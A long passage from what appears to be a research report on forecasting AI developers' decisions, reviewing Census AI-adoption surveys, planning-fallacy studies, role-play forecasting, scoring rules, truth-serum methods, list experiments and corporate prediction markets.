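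Germany's ifo Institute asks manufacturers about their investment plans and later asks how much they invested. Bachmann, Elstner and Hristov (2017), in *Surprise, Surprise*, used these answers to measure how far each firm's investment departed from what it had expected. Such data help identify shared shocks, because when most firms overspend in the same year, the cause is probably the economy, while a mix of overspending and underspending more likely reflects the firms' own circumstances. The capital-spending guidance that AI companies give investors is a similar plan, but it comes from too few companies for their individual errors to offset one another reliably.

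### Expected and actual use of AI in American firms

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey is a large recent test, although it covers firms that use AI, not those that develop it. The Bureau contacts about 200,000 businesses every two weeks, and each business receives the questions once every twelve weeks. Since September 2023 the Bureau has asked whether the business used AI in the last two weeks and whether the respondent thinks it will be using AI during the next six months. The second question is about expectations, although the Bureau has sometimes described the answers as plans.

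Firms were too optimistic at first. In the Census Bureau's *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services* (2023), 6.5 percent of firms expected to be using AI within six months. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) reports that 5.4 percent were using it by the end of February 2024, and that about 6.6 percent expected to be using it by early autumn. Growth then nearly stopped. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) calculates that use grew by 3.9 percentage points, or 68 percent, in the year to September 2025, which implies that it was only about 5.7 percent in September 2024.

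Firms' expectations matched their actual use of AI more closely in 2025. At the start of that year, about 9 percent expected to use AI within six months, and Allen found that actual use had reached that level by the end of June.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, puts AI use in the winter of 2025–26 at 18 percent and expected use within six months at 22 percent. Use averaged about 21 percent between mid-May and late July 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts expected use at 20 to 23 percent across the surveys between December and early May. By early October, use had reached 24.6 percent in Kent Applied's compilation, above the top of that range.

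| When firms answered | Using AI then | Expected to use it within six months | Using AI about six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of February 2024 | 5.4% | 6.6% | about 5.7% |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% | 22% | about 21% |
| Early April 2026 | 19.8% | between 20% and 23% | 24.6% |

A fair test compares these expectations with a forecast of no change, which anybody could make without a survey. In 2024 the no-change forecast would have missed by about 0.3 percentage points, while the firms missed by 0.9. The firms did better for the middle of 2026, when their expectations were about 1 point too high and the no-change forecast was about 3 points too low. For October the no-change forecast was nearly 5 points too low, and the firms' expectations were too low by between 1.6 and 4.6 points, depending on where in the published range the April figure lay.

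A forecaster could also have extended the recent trend. Use rose from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 19.8 percent in early April 2026, and another six months at that pace would have taken it to about 23 percent. In this case the survey of expectations added little to the record of past use.

*AI Expectations and Outcomes*, by Highfill and Samuels, two economists at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, compares firms' expected AI use with their actual use from 2023 to 2026. It describes a learning curve in which adoption first fell short of expectations, then grew faster than expected, and more recently came close to them. The Bureau's *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* found that predictions were on average within 2 percentage points of later use, although accuracy varied greatly by industry. An error of 2 points is small when a fifth of firms use AI, but it would have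 been large in 2024, when only about one in eighteen did.

The improvement may not last, and the economists ask for more years of data before confirming it. According to TechInformed's summary of their paper, more than 20 percent of firms expected at the end of 2025 to use AI, and just over 21 percent were using it in the second quarter of 2026. Firms in finance and in professional and technical services still underestimated how much their use would grow. The faster growth later in 2026 also suggests that forecasts can be accurate partly because conditions are steady.

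Some of the forecasts can't be scored because the survey question changed. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked about AI "in producing goods or services", and it then broadened the question to any business function. Reported use almost doubled. Allen found that it rose by 47 percent in professional services and by 159 percent in manufacturing. A manufacturer that expected in August 2025 to have no AI in production six months later might have been right and still answered yes in February because its marketing staff used a chatbot.

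The Bureau changed the wording again in October 2026, when an executive order led it to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI" and add a note that this was formerly called AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). The first two results after the change were 24.2 and 25.0 percent, close to the 24.6 percent just before it. So far the results show no jump like the one in 2025, but two surveys are too few to rule out a smaller effect.

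Even with constant wording, the two questions cover different periods. A firm that correctly expects to use AI at some point in the next six months may do so in the second month and then stop. It will count as a non-user if the Bureau asks about the last two weeks of the period. Some firms do stop. In early 2024, about 14 percent of firms already using AI did not expect to continue, Fortune (2024) reported. Of the firms not using it, two-thirds expected to remain non-users and 14 percent were unsure.

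Survey totals can also look more accurate than the individual forecasts behind them, because firms that drop their plans are offset by firms that adopt AI unexpectedly. Suppose that 220 of 1,000 firms expect to use AI and 210 later do. If all 210 are among the 220, the conversion rate, meaning the share of firms expecting to use AI that later do, is 95 percent. If 60 of the 210 had expected not to use AI, the rate is only 68 percent. The difference does not matter for forecasting the national adoption rate, but forecasting what one company will do requires the conversion rate, which the published totals do not provide.

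Not everyone who answers for a firm knows its plans. When the Census Bureau tested the questions in interviews in 2023, some respondents worked in finance or accounting and were unfamiliar with their company's technical plans. Bonney and colleagues report that the tests suggested such people would choose "do not know". In the last four surveys of 2025, 10 to 11 percent of respondents chose that answer, even though the question concerned a fairly visible fact about mostly small firms. At an AI developer that restricts information about its models to small groups, many more employees would choose it if they answered accurately.

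## Errors in predicting one's own decisions, and who predicts them better

People can misjudge how likely they are to carry out even their own plans. Manski's best case assumes that respondents judge these chances correctly. Psychologists have tested that assumption by asking people to predict their own behaviour and then recording what they did. Most people did fewer of the things they intended, and did them later, than they had predicted.

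### Plans that run late

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used the term "planning fallacy" for people's confident belief that their own project will go as planned, even though they know that most similar projects ran late. They distinguished between predicting a project by imagining in detail how the work will unfold and predicting it by checking how long similar projects took. People who only imagine the work tend to be too optimistic, because they picture it going smoothly.

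*Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) reports five experiments and surveys on how well university students predict when they will finish tasks. In the first, 37 students near the end of an honours thesis predicted when they would hand it in. The 33 who finished during the study had predicted 34 days on average and took 56. Only 30 percent of the whole group met their best estimate, and fewer than half met even the date they had given for if everything went as badly as it could. The predictions were still informative, because students who predicted later dates generally finished later, with a correlation of .77 between predicted and actual times.

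The students were also confident in their predictions. In the second study, they were on average 74 percent certain that they would finish an academic task by the date they gave, but only 37 percent did. The researchers told some students in advance that their predictions would be checked against the outcomes, and these students were just as optimistic as the others, so a wish to impress the researchers probably doesn't explain the optimism.

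Buehler and his co-authors asked students to think aloud while predicting when they would finish a piece of coursework. On average, 71 percent of a student's remarks were about plans for the work, and only 3 percent were about problems that might arise. Another 7 percent were about past experience, nearly all of them about occasions when things had gone well. The researchers later asked students why a project had finished late. Independent judges rated the causes students gave for their own lateness as more temporary and more specific than those they gave for a friend's. An engineer could similarly dismiss a delayed launch by blaming a hardware failure that is unlikely to happen again. Even if the engineer is right about the hardware, they may overlook that most launches are delayed by one problem or another.

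In the fourth study, students predicted when they would complete a one-hour computer assignment. One group only made a prediction, and another first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished. A third group also worked out when they would finish this assignment if they followed their usual habit, and described how that could happen.

| What students did before predicting | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished in time | Average error in days, early or late |
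|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing special | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% | 1.8 |
| Recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38% | 2.0 |
| Recalled them and applied them to this one | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60% | 1.9 |

Recalling the past did not make students significantly less optimistic unless they also applied it to the new task. Applying it removed the average bias, but individual predictions were no more accurate, because some students now predicted dates that were too late. Removing the average bias is therefore not enough to forecast accurately when a particular model will come out.

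Deadlines also mattered more than students expected. In the second study, 62 students had academic tasks with external deadlines, due in 12.9 days on average. They expected to finish in 5.9 days and took 11.0. Their actual times correlated strongly with the deadlines (.82), but their predictions did so only weakly (.23). By analogy, a date fixed by a customer contract may predict a launch better than the team's own estimate, if the team can meet it.

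### Why strong intentions make poor probabilities

Derek Koehler and Connie Poon offered a related explanation in *Self-Predictions Overweight Strength of Current Intentions* (2006). When people estimate how likely they are to do something, they start with how strongly they intend to do it now, because that is easy to judge. They then adjust too little for everything else that affects whether they act on that intention.

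*On the psychology of self-prediction* (Poon, Koehler and Buehler, 2014) describes two tests from that earlier work. About two weeks before a blood donation clinic on campus, students rated their intention to give blood and estimated the probability that they would. Their estimates closely followed the strength of their intentions. Only 20 percent of the students gave blood, and the donation rate rose less steeply with intention than the estimates did.

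The other test asked people to take part in a later web survey for a student's research. Some heard that their help was crucial to the project, and others that it would merely be useful. Those who heard "crucial" reported stronger intentions and gave higher probabilities of taking part, but they were hardly more likely to do so. A reminder just before the survey hardly affected people's predictions but substantially increased participation. In a follow-up thesis, *Great Expectations*, Wudarzewski found that people typically benefited from reminders but undervalued them beforehand. At an AI company, a speech about the importance of publishing safety tests might therefore raise employees' forecasts of publication more than the chance of it. Giving one person the job and a date might raise the chance of publication more than the forecasts.

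Poon and colleagues then tested plans outside the university. They interviewed shoppers leaving a hardware store with supplies for a home or garden project, and reached 130 of them again a month later. On average, the shoppers had put their chance of finishing within 30 days at 92 percent, and 75 percent finished in that time. In a telephone survey, 266 residents of an Ontario region named a household project or leisure activity they hoped to complete within three months but had not started. They put their chance of completing it at 67 percent on average, and 31 percent did. Respondents aged 40 and over were no more realistic than younger ones.

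The published averages and correlations are enough to calculate Brier scores for these probabilities (lower is better). The telephone survey's probabilities scored about 0.35. Answering 50 percent every time would have scored 0.25, and answering with the base rate of 31 percent would have scored 0.21. In the hardware store, the shoppers' own probabilities and the base rate both scored about 0.19. People's predictions were much more accurate for a project they had started to buy supplies for than for one they only hoped to do.

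The telephone survey also shows the overweighting directly. For each additional point on a ten-point scale of intention strength, the predicted probability of completing the activity was about 8 percentage points higher, but the share who completed it was only about 4 percentage points higher.

Thinking about obstacles first did not make people more realistic. In both surveys, some respondents rated likely difficulties and competing demands before giving a probability, and their probabilities were not significantly lower than those of the others. Respondents had not underrated these obstacles, since three months later they rated the obstacles' impact about the same as they had in advance. Poon and colleagues conclude that people adjust well enough for obstacles they can name but put too much weight on their intention, given how many other obstacles they cannot foresee. This qualifies the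 simpler explanation from the think-aloud study, in which students hardly mentioned problems at all. At an AI developer, listing the known risks to a launch may not make the project lead's estimate any more realistic, because the lead may already have allowed for them.

### Software developers' forecasts of their own working time

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of AI tools that METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran in early 2025. METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided for each task whether the programmer could use AI.

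Before starting, the programmers forecast that AI would cut their working time by 24 percent. Tasks on which they could use AI took 19 percent longer, yet after the study they still estimated that AI had saved them 20 percent. Experience alone did not correct their forecast, because they also misjudged how AI had affected the work they had just done. Practitioners may be similarly unreliable when they recall how accurate their past forecasts were, so a researcher should check what they recall against dated records.

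Outsiders predicted less accurately than the developers themselves. Economics experts forecast that AI would cut working time by 39 percent and machine learning experts forecast 38 percent, even though METR had given them detailed information about the study. Earlier experiments had found savings of 21 and 56 percent, but they used artificial programming tasks, so their results would have been a poor base rate for this trial.

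The trial tested tools that are now old, and its slowdown does not describe current AI. METR began a follow-up with newer tools later in 2025 and, in February 2026, reported an estimate that AI cut working time by about 18 percent for programmers from the original trial and about 4 percent for new recruits. Both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR considered the data unreliable because many programmers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and it thought the true saving was probably larger. The original trial is still useful for comparing forecasts with measurements, but it covered only how long tasks take, and a programmer who misjudges that may still correctly predict whether the company will release a model.

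### Predicting oneself and predicting others

People are often less optimistic about others than about themselves. In *Feeling "holier than thou"*, Epley and Dunning (2000) asked Cornell University students, several weeks before a charity daffodil sale, whether they would buy a flower and how many of their fellow students would. According to The Psychologist's summary, 83 percent expected to buy one and they expected 56 percent of their peers to do so, but only 43 percent of students did. They therefore overestimated their peers' purchases by 13 percentage points and their own by 40.

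In a second experiment, people who imagined receiving $5 for taking part in a study predicted that they would give $2.44 of it to charity and that others would give $1.83. People who actually had the choice gave $1.53 on average. Two further studies by Epley and Dunning suggested that this happened because people used information about how others had behaved when predicting what a peer would do, but were unwilling to apply it to themselves. Voting showed the same pattern, according to The Psychologist. Ninety percent of respondents expected to vote, and respondents expected 67 percent of their peers to vote, but 61 percent voted.

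These studies compare averages. Knowing that about half of all students will buy a flower does not help anyone guess which ones will, but a student's own answer might. Predicting individuals is a harder test, and in *Why and When Peer Prediction Is Superior to Self-Prediction* (2012), Helzer and Dunning found that peers could do better there too. Cornell students predicted their next exam scores, and anonymous peers who knew only each student's previous score predicted them more accurately. The students gave weight to the score they hoped for, while the peers had little information besides the previous score. Osberg and Shrauger (1986) had also found that people predict themselves better when they attend to their own past behaviour.

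But observers can also overcorrect. In the last study by Buehler and colleagues, 123 students acted as observers, each predicting when one student from the fourth study would finish the computer assignment. On average, the students doing the assignment predicted 5.5 days, the observers predicted 8.5, and it took 6.8. The observers mentioned possible problems and past behaviour far more often, yet their average error was 2.7 days, compared with 1.8 for the students themselves, though the difference was not statistically significant. The observers had put too much weight on the students' past behaviour, which was a poor guide because the students finished this assignment earlier than they said they usually did.

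### Deciders, colleagues, junior staff and outsiders

Nobody appears to have run such a comparison inside an AI developer. The table applies the evidence on students, shoppers and programmers to four kinds of people a forecaster could ask about a release.

| Who answers | What they know best | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| The person who decides | Their own intention, and what would change it | Treating a strong intention as a high probability |
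| A close colleague | The plan, and how the decider has acted before | Sharing the team's assumptions, or expecting every past delay to recur |
| A junior employee | The state of their own part of the work | Repeating the official plan, or assuming that other teams are equally ready |
| An outsider with base rates | How often similar plans have held | Missing recent private facts, or choosing the wrong comparison |

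The best source for a forecast depends on how far away the decision is. Once testing has finished, a chief executive's intention to release is strong evidence, as Armstrong's conditions imply, and an outsider's base rate adds little. A year earlier, the executive can foresee later events hardly better than an outsider can, and their strong intention can mislead them. The base rate may then be the better forecast, if comparable cases exist.

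A close colleague has the advantage of seeing both the plan and the record, but seeing the plan may shift their forecast. In the observer study, all observers knew the student's own prediction, and their predictions tended to follow it. Those who also saw the student's thoughts about the assignment predicted 8.0 days, while those who instead saw the student's past completion times predicted 8.8, a small and only marginally significant difference. Colleagues at a company often hear the official release date, so their forecasts are unlikely to be independent of it. A forecaster could ask a colleague for the team's last five planned and actual dates before mentioning the current plan.

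Junior staff can be excellent sources on particular facts, such as whether an evaluation has finished, but not on how managers will interpret the result. It is therefore worth asking them about the work they can see, then combining their answers with outsiders' base rates in a separate step, which a later section describes.

### Why employees' intentions do not add up to a company's decision

A forecaster can add up consumers' purchase plans but can't do the same with employees' answers about a release, because a release is a single decision that depends on many people in different ways.

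Suppose a launch on 1 March requires five teams to finish, and each has an independent 90 percent chance of being ready. If we survey the five leads about their own teams, each can reasonably say their team will be ready. But the probability that all five teams are ready is only 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. The launch therefore has a 41 percent chance of delay, even though no lead was too optimistic.

How opinions are combined can matter as much as the opinions themselves. In an invented example, three executives agree that their company should release a model only if the model is safe enough and the company has enough computing capacity to serve customers.

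| | Safe enough? | Enough capacity? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First executive | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second executive | Yes | No | No |
| Third executive | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the executives vote on the release itself, they reject it by two to one. If a safety committee and an operations committee each decide one of the two conditions by majority vote, both conditions pass and the release goes ahead. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Even if the executives answered a survey fully and honestly, a researcher might not be able to predict the outcome without also knowing how the company makes its decisions.

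Employees may also fail to act on a preference they share. If 100 researchers all want to delay a launch, but each would refuse to work on it only after at least 20 others had, nobody goes first and the launch proceeds. Some may keep working because they fear for their jobs, and others because they believe a less careful company would otherwise take the lead. When dissenters leave, they drop out of the next staff survey, which can then show more support for the company's policy even though nobody has changed their mind.

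Staff can nevertheless force a decision when they coordinate. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless he returned and the board resigned. Altman was back within days. The letter influenced the outcome, but nobody learned how many signatories would have left. It would have been a mistake to count the signatures as forecasts of resignation, because the letter was a threat.

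### Acting out a decision

When several parties react to one another, a forecaster can have people play their roles and see what the players decide. Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong compared this method with others on real conflicts whose outcomes they knew. In one, artists occupied a major gallery to demand government financial support. In another, nurses threatened further strikes over pay, and in a third, a telecommunications company made a hostile takeover bid. Green and Armstrong disguised the conflicts and had forecasters choose among several possible decisions.

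For unaided judgement, people read a description and picked the decision they thought most likely. In what Green and Armstrong called role thinking, they first considered how each party would see the situation. For structured analogies, experts listed similar past conflicts, rated how similar each was, and noted which of the possible decisions its outcome matched. An administrator then derived the forecast mechanically, so that the expert could not replace the comparison with a hunch. In the role-plays, each student in a group was given a part, and the group negotiated until it reached a decision, which counted as the forecast.

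| Method | Who forecast | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | | 28% |
| Unaided judgement | Students | 29% |
| Unaided judgement | Experts | 32% |
| Role thinking | Students | 33% |
| Role thinking | Naval postgraduate students, as experts | 31% |
| Structured analogies | Experts | 46% |
| Acting out the roles | Groups of students | 60% |

The results for role thinking and for acting out the roles come from nine conflicts, in *Role Thinking* (2011). The other results, including those for structured analogies in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (2007), come from eight conflicts. When experts using structured analogies could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one, 60 percent of their forecasts were correct. Green and Armstrong argue that role thinking fails because one person cannot easily work out in their head how several parties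 will respond to one another over a series of moves. Students who acted out the roles did not have to work this out, because they negotiated with each other.

The choice of cases is the weakest part of this evidence. Green and Armstrong picked conflicts that suited the method, with a few identifiable parties and a clear outcome, rather than drawing them at random from a defined set. They also knew the outcomes when they prepared the descriptions and the list of possible decisions, so they could have included small hints unintentionally. Although they collected hundreds of forecasts, all of them concerned the same eight or nine events. If a method's accuracy varied between conflicts with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, its average over nine conflicts would have a standard error of about 8 points, however many students took part. The gap between 31 and 60 percent is probably too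 large for this uncertainty to explain, but the gap between 46 and 60 percent might not be.

Role-play should be better at predicting whether a developer will pause after a regulator, its board and a rival have each made demands than at predicting when a model will pass its security tests. The decision to pause resembles the conflicts in these experiments, but players cannot discover a test result by negotiating. Structured analogies need comparable precedents, and major AI developers have few. An expert could list OpenAI's 2019 decision to withhold the full version of its language model GPT-2, which it released nine months later, but that model was far less capable and much less commercially important than today's models.

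### Role-plays about AI strategy

The best-documented AI role-play is Intelligence Rising, in which teams play governments and technology companies over several years of imagined AI development. Players choose what to research, which products to build and whether to cooperate, and facilitators decide the consequences. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues drew on 43 games run over four years. They reported that races between developers were often destabilising, that teams frequently negotiated international agreements but struggled to maintain them, and that cybersecurity and sudden crises could change the course of a game.

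These are patterns in how players behaved, as facilitators remembered and interpreted them. The designers present the game as a way to explore possible futures and train decision-makers. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of its outcomes with real decisions. This would be difficult because a team's choice in an imagined 2030 depends on events in the game that may never happen. The rules and the facilitators also influence the results. For example, if the rules reward speed, more teams will race. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used about 25 tabletop exercises to help prepare its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. Even if that scenario proved accurate, it would be hard to tell how much the exercises had contributed, since the writers also relied on trend data and their own judgement.

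We therefore cannot assume that AI strategy games would match the 60 percent accuracy in Green and Armstrong's experiments. A fair test would use a real decision due within a few months, such as whether a named developer will release a model that its safety committee has questioned. Several groups would play the game separately, without knowing what the others had decided, and the organisers would record each group's decision before the company announced its own. The organisers could treat the share of groups that chose release as the probability of release, and compare its accuracy with that of the base rate over a series of such decisions.

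## Whether respondents say what they believe, and what asking changes

A practitioner can judge the odds of a release correctly and still tell a researcher something else. Researchers and companies have tried to prevent this with rewards, anonymity and betting markets, but these remove only some of the reasons to misreport. Asking the question can also change what people later do.

### Three reasons to misreport

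Suppose a researcher asks a safety engineer how likely the company is to delay its next model if a security test fails, and the engineer privately thinks the chance is 40 percent.

The engineer might answer 60 percent to look good, since most people want to appear careful. On an ordinary question about deadlines, the same motive would bias the answer in the opposite direction, because competent teams are expected to deliver on time.

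The engineer may also owe the employer confidentiality, or fear for their job. The safest answers are the company's public position, "don't know", or no answer. If the company has publicly promised to delay in such cases, the reported probability of a delay will be too high. If managers have secretly decided on a pause, staff who know may answer as though the old plan stood, and the survey will miss the pause. Fear of retaliation can be well founded. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign lasting promises not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company abandoned this practice after Vox reported it.

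Other respondents want to influence whoever reads the results, and the direction of the bias depends on the audience.

| Intended audience | What the respondent may want | Reported chance of a delay |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals | To discourage them by seeming close to release | Too low |
| Regulators | To show that new rules are unnecessary | Too high |
| Recruits who worry about safety | To attract them | Too high |
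| Investors | To keep them confident about revenue | Too low |
| The public, when a worried employee answers | To raise the alarm about the company | Too low |

An executive who wants a rival to relax would exaggerate the delay. The answer alone does not reveal the motive, since a respondent could say 60 percent out of vanity or to reassure regulators. Anonymity helps with vanity and much of the fear, but it does little to stop respondents from trying to influence readers, because an anonymous total can sway readers as well as a signed statement can.

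### Paying for accurate probabilities

A researcher can penalize inaccurate forecasts by deducting the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, from a respondent's reward. If the respondent believes an event has probability p and reports q, the expected penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². Its derivative with respect to q is 2(q − p), so the expected penalty is lowest when the respondent reports p.

The penalty does little to deter small lies, however, because a report that differs from the belief by d raises the expected penalty by only d². Suppose a researcher pays $100 minus $100 times the penalty. An engineer believes a launch has a 60 percent chance of being on time, and looking fully confident in the team would be worth $40 to them, with proportionately less for lower reports. Reporting 80 percent instead of 60 costs the engineer an expected $4 and brings an extra $8. In general, if the researcher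 deducts w dollars times the penalty and the outside benefit grows by b dollars as the report goes from 0 to 100 percent, a respondent who believes p does best by reporting q = p + b/(2w). Raising w from $100 to $1,000 would cut this engineer's exaggeration from 20 percentage points to 2.

But higher stakes also give a respondent who can affect the outcome more reason to do so. An honest report of 60 percent carries an expected penalty of 0.24, or $24. An engineer able to hold up the launch could report 0 percent, make sure the date slips, and lose nothing. At ten times the stakes, delaying the launch would save the engineer an expected $240.

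Caring about the outcome does not by itself distort the report. If the engineer gains $50,000 from a launch regardless of what they report, they still do best by reporting what they believe, unless they use the reward as insurance against a failed launch. The method fails when they think the report might change the decision. An employee who badly wants a delay, and expects a gloomy forecast to persuade managers, can report whatever serves that purpose and lose at most $100.

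### Prelec's Bayesian truth serum

Scoring rules also need an outcome to score, and some questions never have one, such as whether staff privately trust managers to respect a failed test. The psychologist Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, which he published in 2004, rewards honest answers to questions of this kind. Each respondent answers and also predicts what percentage of people will give each answer. The respondent's score is:

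score = ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ)

Here k is the answer the respondent chose, x̄ₖ is the share of people who chose it, and ȳₖ is the geometric mean of the shares that people predicted for it. The respondent's own prediction for answer j is yⱼ, and α is a positive number that sets how much predictions count. The first part of the formula rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. The second part is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other.

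For example, 1,000 employees say whether their managers would release a model that had failed a security test, and predict how the others will answer. Forty percent say yes, while the geometric means of the predictions are 25 percent for yes and 72 percent for no. On the first part of the score, everyone who said yes gets ln(0.40 / 0.25) = 0.47, and everyone who said no gets ln(0.60 / 0.72) = −0.18. On the second part, with α equal to 1, someone who predicted 35 percent yes loses less than 0.01, and someone who predicted 10 percent loses 0.31.

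Honesty is rewarded because people treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. An employee who distrusts the managers expects more colleagues to share that view than a trusting employee would. The distrustful employee therefore expects the group to underestimate how common distrust is, and so expects "yes" to be the answer most likely to be surprisingly common. Prelec's proof assumes that respondents share the same background beliefs, update them correctly and expect others to be honest.

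The proof also requires many respondents, and the number needed can't be known in advance because it depends on their background beliefs. Witkowski and Parkes (2014), in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*, give an example with three people. All three think there is a 70 percent chance that 80 percent of people hold a certain opinion, and a 30 percent chance that only 10 percent do. A person who holds the opinion has an expected score of −0.45 for admitting it and 0.30 for denying it.

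Witkowski and Parkes's version works with three or more people, but only for yes/no questions. The researcher takes a second respondent's prediction, moves it up if the first respondent said yes or down if they said no, and scores the adjusted prediction against a third respondent's answer, using a quadratic rule like the Brier score. In the same three-person case, the honest answer has an expected score of 0.79 on this part and the false one 0.66.

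John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) tried the original method on working professionals in *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling*. They asked more than 2,000 psychologists about dubious research practices and told some of them that a donation to charity would depend on how honest their answers were. Of that group, 1.7 percent admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6 percent of the others. If few people confess to things they have not done, the higher figure is closer to the truth. But an AI developer's employee who fears dismissal has much more at stake than a charity donation. The method also rewards a sincere opinion whether or not it is correct, so it cannot correct for a mistaken belief that a whole company shares.

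### Anonymity and list experiments

A researcher who promises confidentiality knows who said what but agrees not to reveal it. When collection is properly anonymous, even the researcher does not know who said what, so an employer or a court cannot get the names from them. Anonymity makes it harder to pay respondents for accuracy, because the researcher must later find the right person to pay. A code that only the respondent holds can help.

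Anonymity protects respondents less in small teams. If a researcher reports that all four members of a security team expect a pause, readers know what each of them said. If only three expect one, the fourth knows how every colleague answered. Combined details can also identify people, because a company may have only one manager who joined in 2022 and works on biological risks. Researchers can withhold results for groups smaller than, say, ten people, but the teams that know most about a coming decision are often smaller than that.

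A list experiment estimates how many people hold a sensitive belief without asking any of them about it directly. The researcher randomly divides respondents into two groups. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I have worked here for more than two years". The other sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I expect managers to override a failed safety test". Respondents report only how many statements apply to them. If the averages are 1.9 and 2.2, the difference of 0.3 means that about 30 percent of people hold the sensitive belief.

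This protection makes the estimate much less precise. If the counts have a standard deviation of 1, two groups of 50 people give an estimate with a standard error of 20 percentage points. Reducing it to 4.5 points takes about 1,000 people in each group, while a direct question gives similar precision with only 100 people. The researcher also learns only a share for the whole group, so cannot later compare one person's answer with what that person did. Anyone who reports that all five statements apply loses the protection.

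Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) compared list experiments with direct questions in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* and found that reluctance to answer frankly usually distorted direct answers by less than 10 percentage points. A small direct survey may therefore be more accurate than a list experiment of the same size. But the experiments mostly asked the public about subjects such as voting and prejudice, where a frank answer rarely puts anyone's job at risk.

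### Prediction markets inside companies

In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay out if a certain event happens. If a share that pays $1 sells for 70 cents, traders as a group treat the event as roughly 70 percent likely. Anyone who thinks the price is wrong can profit by trading against it, so employees have a reason to trade on what they know, and they don't have to explain it to a manager.

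Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied markets at Google, Ford and a basic-materials company they call Firm X. The prizes were modest. Google raffled $10,000 a quarter among its traders, and Firm X rewarded its most successful traders only with publicity. Even so, the markets' forecasts had lower mean squared errors than the experts' forecasts at all three companies. The comparisons below come from an earlier draft, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013).

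| Company | What traders forecast | Source of the expert forecast | Market's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Demand for its products | Ranges set by product managers | About a quarter lower |
| Ford | Weekly car sales | The company's official forecaster | About a quarter lower |
| Firm X | Economic statistics | Ranges and thresholds set by experts | 8–9% lower |

The Ford comparison is the toughest because the company relied on its official forecasts to plan production. But it covers only 78 forecasts over 13 weeks, and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.104). None of the comparisons involved a decision by the company itself.

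Google's 38 markets on whether projects would finish on time are closer to questions about a model release, and their traders were far too optimistic. Cowgill and Zitzewitz estimate that, after allowing for other biases, prices overstated the chance of finishing on time by about 24 percentage points. Traders showed no statistically significant optimism about demand or product quality, and they were too pessimistic about news from outside Google.

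At Google, people who worked on a project, and their friends, tended to bet on its success. They may have wanted to impress management or overrated their own team. Part of the optimism was probably sincere, because it rose and fell with the company's share price. When the shares rose 2 percent, bets on outcomes that were good for Google were priced 3 to 4 points higher, but the effect soon disappeared. Recent recruits were also more optimistic, possibly because they mistook targets for forecasts. Google advised its staff to set targets they would meet only 65 percent of the time.

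By the end of the two-and-a-half-year sample, the optimism in Google's prediction markets had largely disappeared. Experienced and successful traders bet against it, and traders who did badly were more likely to stop trading. A market on major AI releases would give its traders far fewer outcomes to learn from. They might also copy each other. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) found strong correlations between the trades of people at Google who sat within a few feet of one another.

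Managers may not welcome the results. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four cases at other companies in which senior managers closed or restricted an internal market after prices indicated problems with a project. In *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*, Schwarz describes the company's second internal market, which he launched in 2020. Two years later it included a contest on large language models, with questions such as whether Google would add them to Gmail by a certain date. After ChatGPT appeared, Schwarz concluded that forecasts about Microsoft and OpenAI would have been more useful to executives. Forecasting a rival's progress also avoids most internal politics. Schwarz mentions that Anthropic has launched its own market for decision-makers.

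### Statements that carry legal liability

A company that sells shares to the public must publish a prospectus. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue for damages if the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, contains an untrue statement of a material fact or leaves out one that readers need to avoid being misled. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and underwriters can defend themselves by showing that they investigated carefully, but the company cannot. Congress gave companies some protection for later forecasts that turn out wrong, but not for forecasts made in an initial public offering.

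Liability for false statements makes a prospectus better evidence of sincerity than an interview or a survey answer. If a company writes in a prospectus that it intends to delay a project, the statement is false if the company has no such plan, but not if it honestly held the plan and later dropped it. Liability therefore gives a forecaster reason to trust that the intention was real, but much less reason to expect the company to carry it out.

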